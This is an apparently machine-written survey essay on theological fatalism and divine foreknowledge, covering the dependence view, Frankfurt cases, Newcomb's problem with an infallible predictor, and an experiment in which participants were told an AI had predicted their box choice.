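Origen of Alexandria, writing in the third century, said that God knows things beforehand because they are going to happen, not the other way around. Trenton Merricks revived this idea in 2009, and it is now the basis of the dependence view, which holds that past facts explained by what we later do are not fixed before we do it.

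The "because" matters, since the counterfactuals hold in both directions. If you were not going to answer, God would not have believed that you would, and if God had believed that you would not answer, you would not answer. But the explanation runs only from your act to God's belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Swenson argued in 2016 that only the part of the past that does not depend on the future is fixed. Andrew Law would drop the fixity of the past altogether and say that whatever is independent of what you do is fixed for you. On Law's account, the past seems fixed because nearly all of it is independent of us.

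This seems to be the best argument for the dependence view. We are certain that it is too late to do anything about spilled milk, but we can't tell from this whether it is too late because the spill is past or because the spill doesn't depend on anything you do now. To find out, we need a case where something past does depend on what you will do.

Patrick Todd (2013) challenged the view that God's past belief leaves you free because it depends on what you will do. Suppose that God foresaw what you will do tomorrow and punished you for it yesterday. The punishment depends on what you will do, just as God's belief does. But surely nothing you do tomorrow could make it the case that you were never punished. If so, the act is unavoidable, and Todd sees no reason to treat God's belief differently. Hunt (2017) makes the same point with a variation on van Inwagen's stone slab, in which God carves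 a record of Jones's mowing into a distant planet a century in advance. If the carving is fixed and God's belief is not, the belief would seem to be less real than the carving, which is an odd view for a theist to hold.

Swenson and Law reply with stories about time travel. Suppose that a woman who will step into a time machine tomorrow arrived here last week. Her arrival is past, but it depends on her departure, and it is less obvious that she can no longer choose to stay at home. In 2022 Taylor Cyr used time travel to argue against the dependence view, describing an agent whose future act a time traveller already knows about. The traveller's knowledge depends on the act, yet the agent does not seem able to do otherwise. Law answered in 2023 that Cyr had confused what is open as far as anyone knows with what is open to the agent, and that Cyr's verdict rests on the intuition that *all* past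 facts are fixed, which is the point in dispute.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a bank alarm that sends its signal back in time, so the police set out some minutes before the teller presses the button. Once they are on their way, can the teller still decide not to press it? It seems the teller refrains only if the system has malfunctioned, perhaps because a short circuit set off the receiver at the police station. An infallible God's way of forming beliefs cannot malfunction, so God's past belief about what you will do doesn't leave you even that possibility.

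A dependence theorist has to say instead that if the teller had refrained, the police would never have set out. This is consistent but hard to believe while watching the police car, and Todd's case produces much the same reaction. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini complain more generally that dependence theorists assume the ability to do otherwise without arguing for it. In 2020, Cyr and Law defended the assumption as a legitimate starting point. Intuition is probably on Todd's side here, though it may be unreliable because people have little experience of being punished in advance.

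### Is the past necessary at all?

Zagzebski has a more radical doubt, about whether the past has its own kind of necessity at all. When people say there is no use crying over spilled milk, they mean that nobody can now cause it not to have spilled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may have less to do with the past itself than with the rule that causes come before their effects. If we came to think that some effects precede their causes, we might stop calling the past necessary. And if the past is necessary only in the sense that we cannot cause or prevent it, that necessity isn't special to the past, because there are also future events we cannot prevent.

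In a 2024 book, *Fatalism and the Logic of Time*, Zagzebski argues that no kind of necessity could have all three of the features that the fatalist needs:

- the past has it simply for being past, and the future does not;
- some statements about the past entail statements about the future;
- whatever a necessary statement entails is necessary too.

If a past fact is necessary and entails a future fact, the future fact is necessary too, with a kind of necessity that was supposed to belong only to the past. This problem arises before any claim about free will is made. Under determinism, a past state of the world would raise the same problem.

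The fatalist can try to restate the argument without appealing to necessity. If nobody can now cause a past event not to have happened, and that event could not possibly have happened without a certain later event, then perhaps nobody can now cause the later event not to happen. If this principle is true, God's past belief that you will answer the telephone means that you cannot now cause yourself not to answer. Libertarians cannot lightly reject the principle, because it resembles the one they use to argue that determinism rules out free will. Zagzebski's objection therefore weakens the idea of a special necessity of the past more than it weakens the argument against freedom.

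### Unable to do otherwise, and free

On Hunt's reading, Augustine accepts that God's past belief is fixed but denies that it removes freedom. "A man does not therefore sin because God foreknew that he would sin," Augustine wrote in *The City of God*. Elsewhere he says that God foreknows many things without causing them, just as you remember many things you did not do. Perhaps, then, you cannot avoid answering the telephone, but you still answer freely because God's belief plays no part in getting you to answer. This view rejects step 9 of the fatalist argument, the principle of alternate possibilities.

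Hardly anyone questioned that principle until 1969, when Harry Frankfurt published an example in which a man named Black wants Jones to commit a murder. Hunt changes the murder to mowing the lawn. Black has a device that can control Jones's brain, and it will make Jones decide to mow only if he does not decide to on his own. In fact he does, so the device never acts. It seems that Jones could not have decided otherwise, and yet he is as responsible for his decision as he would have been if Black had not been there.

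The example has two well-known weaknesses. First, Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide, and Jones may still have been able to show a different one. Fischer calls this small alternative a "flicker of freedom". Second, Widerker asks how the sign is connected to the decision. If the sign causally determines the decision, libertarians will not agree that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones can still decide otherwise.

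Zagzebski doubts that the example would help Augustine even if it worked. Black's device does nothing in the actual world but would take over in nearby possible worlds where Jones wavers, and this contrast makes the example persuasive. God's foreknowledge doesn't take over in any world and has the same relation to what Jones does in all of them, so the verdict about Black does not automatically carry over to God.

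Hunt replies that Augustine doesn't need to rely on the verdict in Frankfurt's case. People judge Jones responsible because the device played no role in his decision and removing it would have changed nothing that happened. The same is true of God's belief, so foreknowledge is itself a counterexample. Hunt thinks it is a better one than Frankfurt's because God does not wait for a sign, so there are no flickers, and because God's belief removes the alternatives without causing anything.

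Hunt also presents the fatalist with a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If the argument goes wrong before step 8, which says that you cannot do otherwise, it fails. If it reaches step 8, the person it describes cannot do otherwise but acts entirely on their own, for reasons that God's belief does not help to explain, so the argument fails at step 9, which is false.

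Someone who thinks that freedom is the ability to do otherwise will judge the same person unfree. Hunt answers that what matters is being the source of one's act. Alternatives usually come with that, as red spots usually come with measles, but a patient with a weak immune system can have measles without the spots. This answer will not convince everyone, but it avoids the problems raised by the slabs and punishments, because Hunt can agree that the carving on the distant planet is as fixed as any other carving, and that Jones cannot avoid mowing, and still say that Jones mows freely. The dependence view also starts from the thought that God holds the belief because of the act, but it uses that thought to conclude that the past belief is not fixed, which is harder to accept in these cases.

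Fischer agrees with Hunt that foreknowledge removes alternatives but not responsibility. Unlike Hunt, he says the same about causal determinism. He asks why a libertarian should treat the two differently, since in both cases something wholly outside Jones is sufficient for his mowing. Hunt answers that God's belief guarantees the mowing without explaining it, whereas in a determined world conditions from before Jones was born would explain it fully. Hunt's position is therefore still libertarian, though it gives up the alternatives that most libertarians want to keep.

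### Giving up libertarian freedom

One can also accept the fatalist's conclusion, as Jonathan Edwards did. He used the argument as partial support for a Calvinist denial of libertarian freedom. His version, which Plantinga quotes, closely resembles Pike's later one.

Few religious thinkers have given up libertarian freedom because of the argument from foreknowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most who reject such freedom do so because they think God's power extends to everything that happens, including human choices. Augustine, for example, later wrote that he had tried hard to defend the free decision of the will but that God's grace had won, yet he always regarded the argument from foreknowledge as a failure. People who give up libertarian freedom can hold that an act may be free even if something earlier determined it, or that nobody has free will. If God determines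 every choice, the fatalist argument adds little, because God's decree would settle what you do with the telephone whether or not God had a belief about it.

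## Newcomb's problem with a predictor who cannot be wrong

Placing God outside time exempts God from the fatalist argument, and denying that human beings have libertarian freedom exempts us, but both leave the argument unchanged. Hunt's *Theological Fatalism as an Aporetic Problem* replaces God with Gox, an imaginary being stipulated to be infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar being, Gud, who exists in time, and also replaces human beings with Eleutherians, extraterrestrials stipulated to have libertarian freedom. If Gud believed yesterday that an Eleutherian will answer the telephone tomorrow, the argument's ten steps follow as before.

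*What Is the Problem of Theological Fatalism?* (Hunt 1998) argues that a timeless God solves only a problem for theology, because the fatalist argument still applies to a being like Gud. Hunt compares this with Zeno's argument that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise that has a head start. Nobody would think the puzzle solved if Achilles turned out to be lame, because any fast runner could take his place. An open theist can answer that Gud is impossible, since nobody could infallibly know a free act beforehand. But Hunt finds it so implausible that mere knowledge could take away freedom that he expects a mistake in the later steps of the fatalist argument. If there is one, God can keep foreknowledge too.

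### Two boxes and a prediction

Hunt mentions Newcomb's problem as a related puzzle that can be stated without God. William Newcomb, of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Craig (1987) applies it to God in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*.

An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted your choice, and put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would one-box. You know all this, and nobody can now change what is in the boxes.

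| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that the million is either in the closed box or not, and in both cases you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Nozick adds a friend who can see into the closed box from the other side. Whatever your friend sees, they will hope you take both.

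The case for one-boxing is that people who do it nearly always become millionaires. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. The average payoffs are then:

- one-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- two-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this accurate for one-boxing to pay more on average. If the accuracy is p, one-boxing yields $1,000,000p on average and two-boxing yields $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p. These are equal when p is 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss, so by this calculation one-boxing is better at any higher accuracy.

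Two-boxers accept the arithmetic but think it is the wrong basis for the choice. Nozick imagines a man whose father was one of two men, one of whom had a fatal hereditary disease that also makes people studious. The man slightly prefers graduate school to a career in baseball. Choosing graduate school would be a sign that he has the disease, but choosing baseball would not protect him from it. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball because of what the choice would indicate. Two-boxers think one-boxers make the same mistake when they give up $1,000 for good news about the closed box.

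If the predictor's accuracy is exactly 1, the choice seems to be between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The other two outcomes, $0 and $1,001,000, never happen with an inerrant predictor and are impossible with an infallible one. The argument for two-boxing compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 with $0 if it isn't. With an infallible predictor, then, each comparison includes an outcome that could not occur.

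### Does one-boxing vindicate freedom?

Craig argues that if the predictor is God, one-boxing is right. If you were to take both boxes, God would have believed that you would and left the closed box empty, so you would get only $1,000. If you were to take only the closed box, God would have believed that instead and put the million in it.

These are backtracking conditionals, and many two-boxers reject them. David Lewis held that when we ask what would have happened if you had chosen differently, we should normally hold the past fixed. On this view, someone about to take both boxes would be $1,000 poorer if they took only one. Terence Horgan replied that in this case we should hold the predictor's accuracy fixed and let the past vary, because you are nearly certain that the prediction is right. He later called the dispute a "hopeless stalemate".

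Craig thinks that infallibility ends the stalemate, because there is no possible world in which you take both boxes and find the million. Lewis, as Craig reports, recommended two-boxing even against an infallible predictor. He admitted that two-boxers would get only $1,000, but said that the riches were reserved for irrational people. His reply is coherent if the predictor is certain to be right but could have been wrong. If the predictor could not possibly be wrong, however, the two-boxer cannot defend his choice by saying that with one box "I would be $1,000 poorer", because that would require him to take only the closed box and find it empty, which is impossible. Craig seems to have the stronger argument.

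Craig also argues that if one-boxing is right because God's belief would have been different had you chosen differently, then God's belief depends on your choice. He denies that this involves backward causation, because your choice only makes a statement about the future true, and God knows all true statements. He concludes that you can be free even though God foreknows your choice, because foreknowledge implies only that you *will* not choose otherwise, not that you *cannot*.

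In *Critical Notice*, a review of a later book by Craig, Fischer (1992) objects that this use of the puzzle assumes what is in dispute. In the puzzle, you are free to take one box or both. Making God the predictor adds the assumption that he foreknows this free choice, but the fatalist denies that anyone could foreknow a free choice. Fischer finds it odd that Craig allows himself this assumption while accusing fatalists of begging the question when they appeal to the fixity of the past.

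Fischer also argues that a backtracking conditional doesn't show that you have an ability. Suppose that strong chains hold Fischer to his desk. It may be true that if he left his office, he would not have been chained to the desk, but this doesn't show that he can leave. Similarly, it may be true that if you took both boxes, God would have believed something else, but this doesn't show that you can take both. If God's belief is a hard fact about the past, the conditional may even suggest that you can't. Craig could reply that beliefs don't hold a person down as chains do. The example still shows that the conditional is not enough by itself, so Craig needs a separate argument that you can take both boxes.

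Dennis Ahern concluded in 1979 that the paradox is unresolved. According to Craig, Ahern thought that if God has foreknowledge, either we control God's past beliefs without backward causation, or an otherwise free act becomes unfree simply because someone foreknows it. Ahern found both implausible. A one-boxer, for instance, knows that the two boxes contain $1,001,000 but has to say "if I had taken both, I would not have got it". Craig replies that if foreknowledge leads to a contradiction, Ahern should reject foreknowledge. This is too hasty if the two options are merely implausible, since one of them could still be true.

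### Fischer's asymmetry

Fischer (2001), in *Newcomb's Problem*, defends an answer that does not depend on backtracking conditionals. You can only add to the past you actually have, so you should decide by considering only possible situations that share that past. If the predictor is merely inerrant and the million is in the closed box, you take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000 in one of these situations. If the closed box is empty, you can still get $1,000 rather than nothing by taking both. So you should take both. If the predictor is infallible, there is no possible situation in which you take both boxes and the million is there, and Fischer recommends one-boxing.

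Erik Carlson objected in 1998 to Fischer's treatment of the inerrant predictor. Suppose you can take one box or both, and the million would be there if you took one but not if you took both. Then it seems you can bring about either a situation in which the predictor put the million in the box or one in which the predictor did not. These situations have different pasts, so at most one of them can share the actual past.

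Fischer replies with the example of a man who cannot bring himself to pick up a snake because of a childhood event. If he were to pick it up, that event would never have happened, but it does not follow that he can bring about a situation in which it never happened. In general, even if something would be the case if you acted, you may not be able to bring it about.

The snake example is less helpful than it looks, because the man cannot pick up the snake, whereas Carlson and Fischer agree that you can take both boxes. If the million is there, Fischer has to say that you can take both and leave with $1,001,000, although if you did take both, you would leave with $1,000. This is consistent, but a one-boxer will ask why you should decide by what you could get rather than what you would get.

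Jordan Howard Sobel disputed the other half of the asymmetry in 1998, denying that Fischer's approach makes one-boxing rational when the predictor is infallible. One difficulty is that, on Fischer's principles, you cannot take both boxes if the million is already in the closed box, and you cannot take only the closed box if it is empty. You have only one option and don't know which it is, so anyone who advises you to one-box is recommending something you either cannot avoid or cannot do.

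Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit accepted something like this in 1972. They thought such a predictor would show that free choice is an illusion, but that you would have to act as if you had it. Perhaps this is enough to make one-boxing good advice, since you still have to make up your mind, and you know that everyone who settles on one box gets rich. But you would then be finding out what you are going to do rather than choosing among things you could do. Someone who accepts the dependence view can say instead that both options are open and that the contents of the box depend on which you take. Newcomb's problem therefore can't settle whether God's past belief is fixed, because we have to answer that question before we can say what the chooser is able to do.

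### How the predictor might know

Nozick thought that no problem remained if the predictor sees the future. He reasoned that such a predictor is no more likely to be wrong than someone standing beside you and watching, so you should take only the closed box. J. L. Mackie thought that seeing the future would require backward causation, in which your choice causes the earlier prediction, and the prediction then determines whether the money is in the box.

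Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, excludes predictors who see the future and asks how a predictor in the ordinary physical world could succeed. Such a predictor might sort people by background and look at how similar people chose. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps from library records or bowling scores. Neal recommends two-boxing in this case because your choice cannot change your background or what is in the box.

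An accuracy of 99.99% would be much harder to reach, because your decision might depend on whether you recall a particular memory or whether your pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal argues that the predictor would have to simulate your thoughts in detail, and assumes that such a simulation would be conscious. You then couldn't tell, while thinking about the boxes, whether you were the real chooser or the simulation.

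If you are the real chooser, leaving the open box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, your choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in the closed box, so one-boxing gains the real chooser $1,000,000. With an even chance of being either, the expected advantage of one-boxing is ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. This calculation counts only the effects of your choice, as causal decision theory does. Causal decision theory usually recommends two-boxing, but here it recommends one-boxing, as does evidential decision theory, which treats your choice as evidence of what was predicted. The calculation assumes that a simulation would care about the real chooser's money, and Neal thinks it would be bizarre if it did not.

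Neal also notes that quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, so simulation would not make a predictor infallible. In a deterministic world, a predictor could in principle calculate your choice with no possibility of error. But you would then lack libertarian freedom whether or not anyone did the calculation.

### Do the causes remove freedom?

*Foreknowledge requires determinism* (Todd, 2022) argues that no one can have infallible foreknowledge of an action unless that action is determined. Pike had said that his argument would still work if Jones's mowing had no cause. Todd asks what would then stop Jones from refraining. On Todd's view, something can make you unable to do a thing as basic as trying to raise your hand only if it at least partly causes what you do, or might do so if you were about to do something else. The second possibility covers devices like Black's, which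 would intervene if Jones wavered. God's belief does not affect Jones in either way.

Yet Todd thinks the fatalist argument succeeds, and that a foreknown act is therefore unavoidable. If God's belief does not make the act unavoidable, something else must, and Todd thinks the best candidate is a set of earlier causes that determine the act. God could be certain of the act only if such causes were in place. The belief and the act would then both result from them, as a falling barometer and a storm both result from low pressure. The belief would be evidence that you are not free, but it would not make you unfree.

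Todd uses the example of the chains against Fischer. If Jones stood up, the chains would have to be absent, but that does not explain how they keep him from standing. Todd thinks Fischer likewise fails to explain how God's belief keeps Jones from doing otherwise, since he says only that the belief would have to be different if Jones did. Hunt has a similar problem, because he agrees that foreknowledge makes acts unavoidable but finds it preposterous that it could make people any less responsible for them. Todd thinks it is stranger to say that foreknowledge makes acts unavoidable than to say that it reduces responsibility for them.

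Fischer and Ryan Wasserman both replied in 2025. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that if freedom is, as Carl Ginet put it, the freedom to add to the given past, it is unclear why only causes could limit it. If the past were incompatible with your refraining from an act, you could add only that act.

Todd uses the fatalist argument and the principle that only causes can take away basic abilities to conclude that nobody can infallibly foreknow an undetermined act. Craig accepts something like that principle but thinks that God does foreknow such acts, so he rejects the fatalist argument instead. Todd's principle makes it harder to hold that foreknowledge removes the power to do otherwise in an undetermined world, but it does not show which of the remaining views is right.

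### Predictions that people can defy

So far the predictor has kept the prediction secret. Suppose instead that the predictor announces it, and that you are set on defying it. If you hear "you will take both boxes", you take only the closed one, and if you hear "you will take only the closed box", you take both. These are the only possible predictions, so whichever one the predictor announces will be false. An announced prediction can be right only if the person would still do the predicted thing after hearing it.

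This limits only what a predictor can tell you. The predictor could still know exactly how you would react to each announcement and what you will do if you hear nothing, and could write the correct prediction on a card and keep it hidden.

Making the closed box transparent has the same effect as announcing the prediction. Craig says that a one-boxer who can see the million would know that if they took both boxes, the money would turn out to be unreal. It seems simpler to say that an infallible predictor could never play this version with someone determined to defy the prediction.

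The ability to defy a prediction is not evidence of free will, because a machine can have it too. Fischer discusses John Earman's example of a rocket that can fire a probe into its own past. The rocket is programmed to fire the probe unless a sensor has already detected it returning, so the rocket fires if and only if it does not fire. Earman concluded that there are no such loops in time. Craig concluded only that, if there are, no such rocket exists and works properly. Fischer thinks it reasonable to go further and say that, if there are, nobody *can* build a working rocket of this kind.

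### An experiment with a supposed AI predictor

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested how people behave when they think that something has predicted their choice. They ran four online studies with 1,305 participants. In the basic game, box A held $1 and box B held either $3 or nothing. They told some participants that an AI system had predicted their choice and filled box B accordingly, and told others that a random device had determined what was in it. No algorithm actually made predictions. In the first study, for example, the "AI" prediction was always one-boxing. The results therefore show how people reason when they believe in a predictor, not whether an accurate prediction would leave them free.

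In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only box B when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 in the random condition. The difference was larger in the second study, which had 601 people. In that study, 45.0% took only box B with the supposed AI predictor and 42.0% did so when they first answered questions from a chatbot, compared with 15.3% with a random device. Across the two studies, the AI story multiplied the odds of taking only box B by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

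The third study used imaginary situations. In one, a company has already made its decision by predicting whether you would attend another job interview, and you must choose whether to attend. People made the choice corresponding to one-boxing in 26.7% of cases with an AI predictor, 36.6% with a human expert and 10.6% with no prediction, so the effect is not limited to AI.

Naito and Shirado suggest that the prediction led people to treat their own choice as evidence of what was in the box. This may be part of the explanation, but people's estimates of the AI's accuracy don't fit it very well. With these smaller prizes, one-boxing has the higher average payoff only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. In the second study, participants on average thought the AI would match their choice about 62% of the time, and one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. Participants'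 beliefs about free will and determinism were not associated with their choices either.

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. For about half of them, the "AI" always predicted two-boxing, so box B was always empty. One-boxing became less common in this group, but 30.6% still took only box B in the fifth round. The "AI" never changed its predictions, but their accuracy across both groups rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds because more people had started doing what it predicted.
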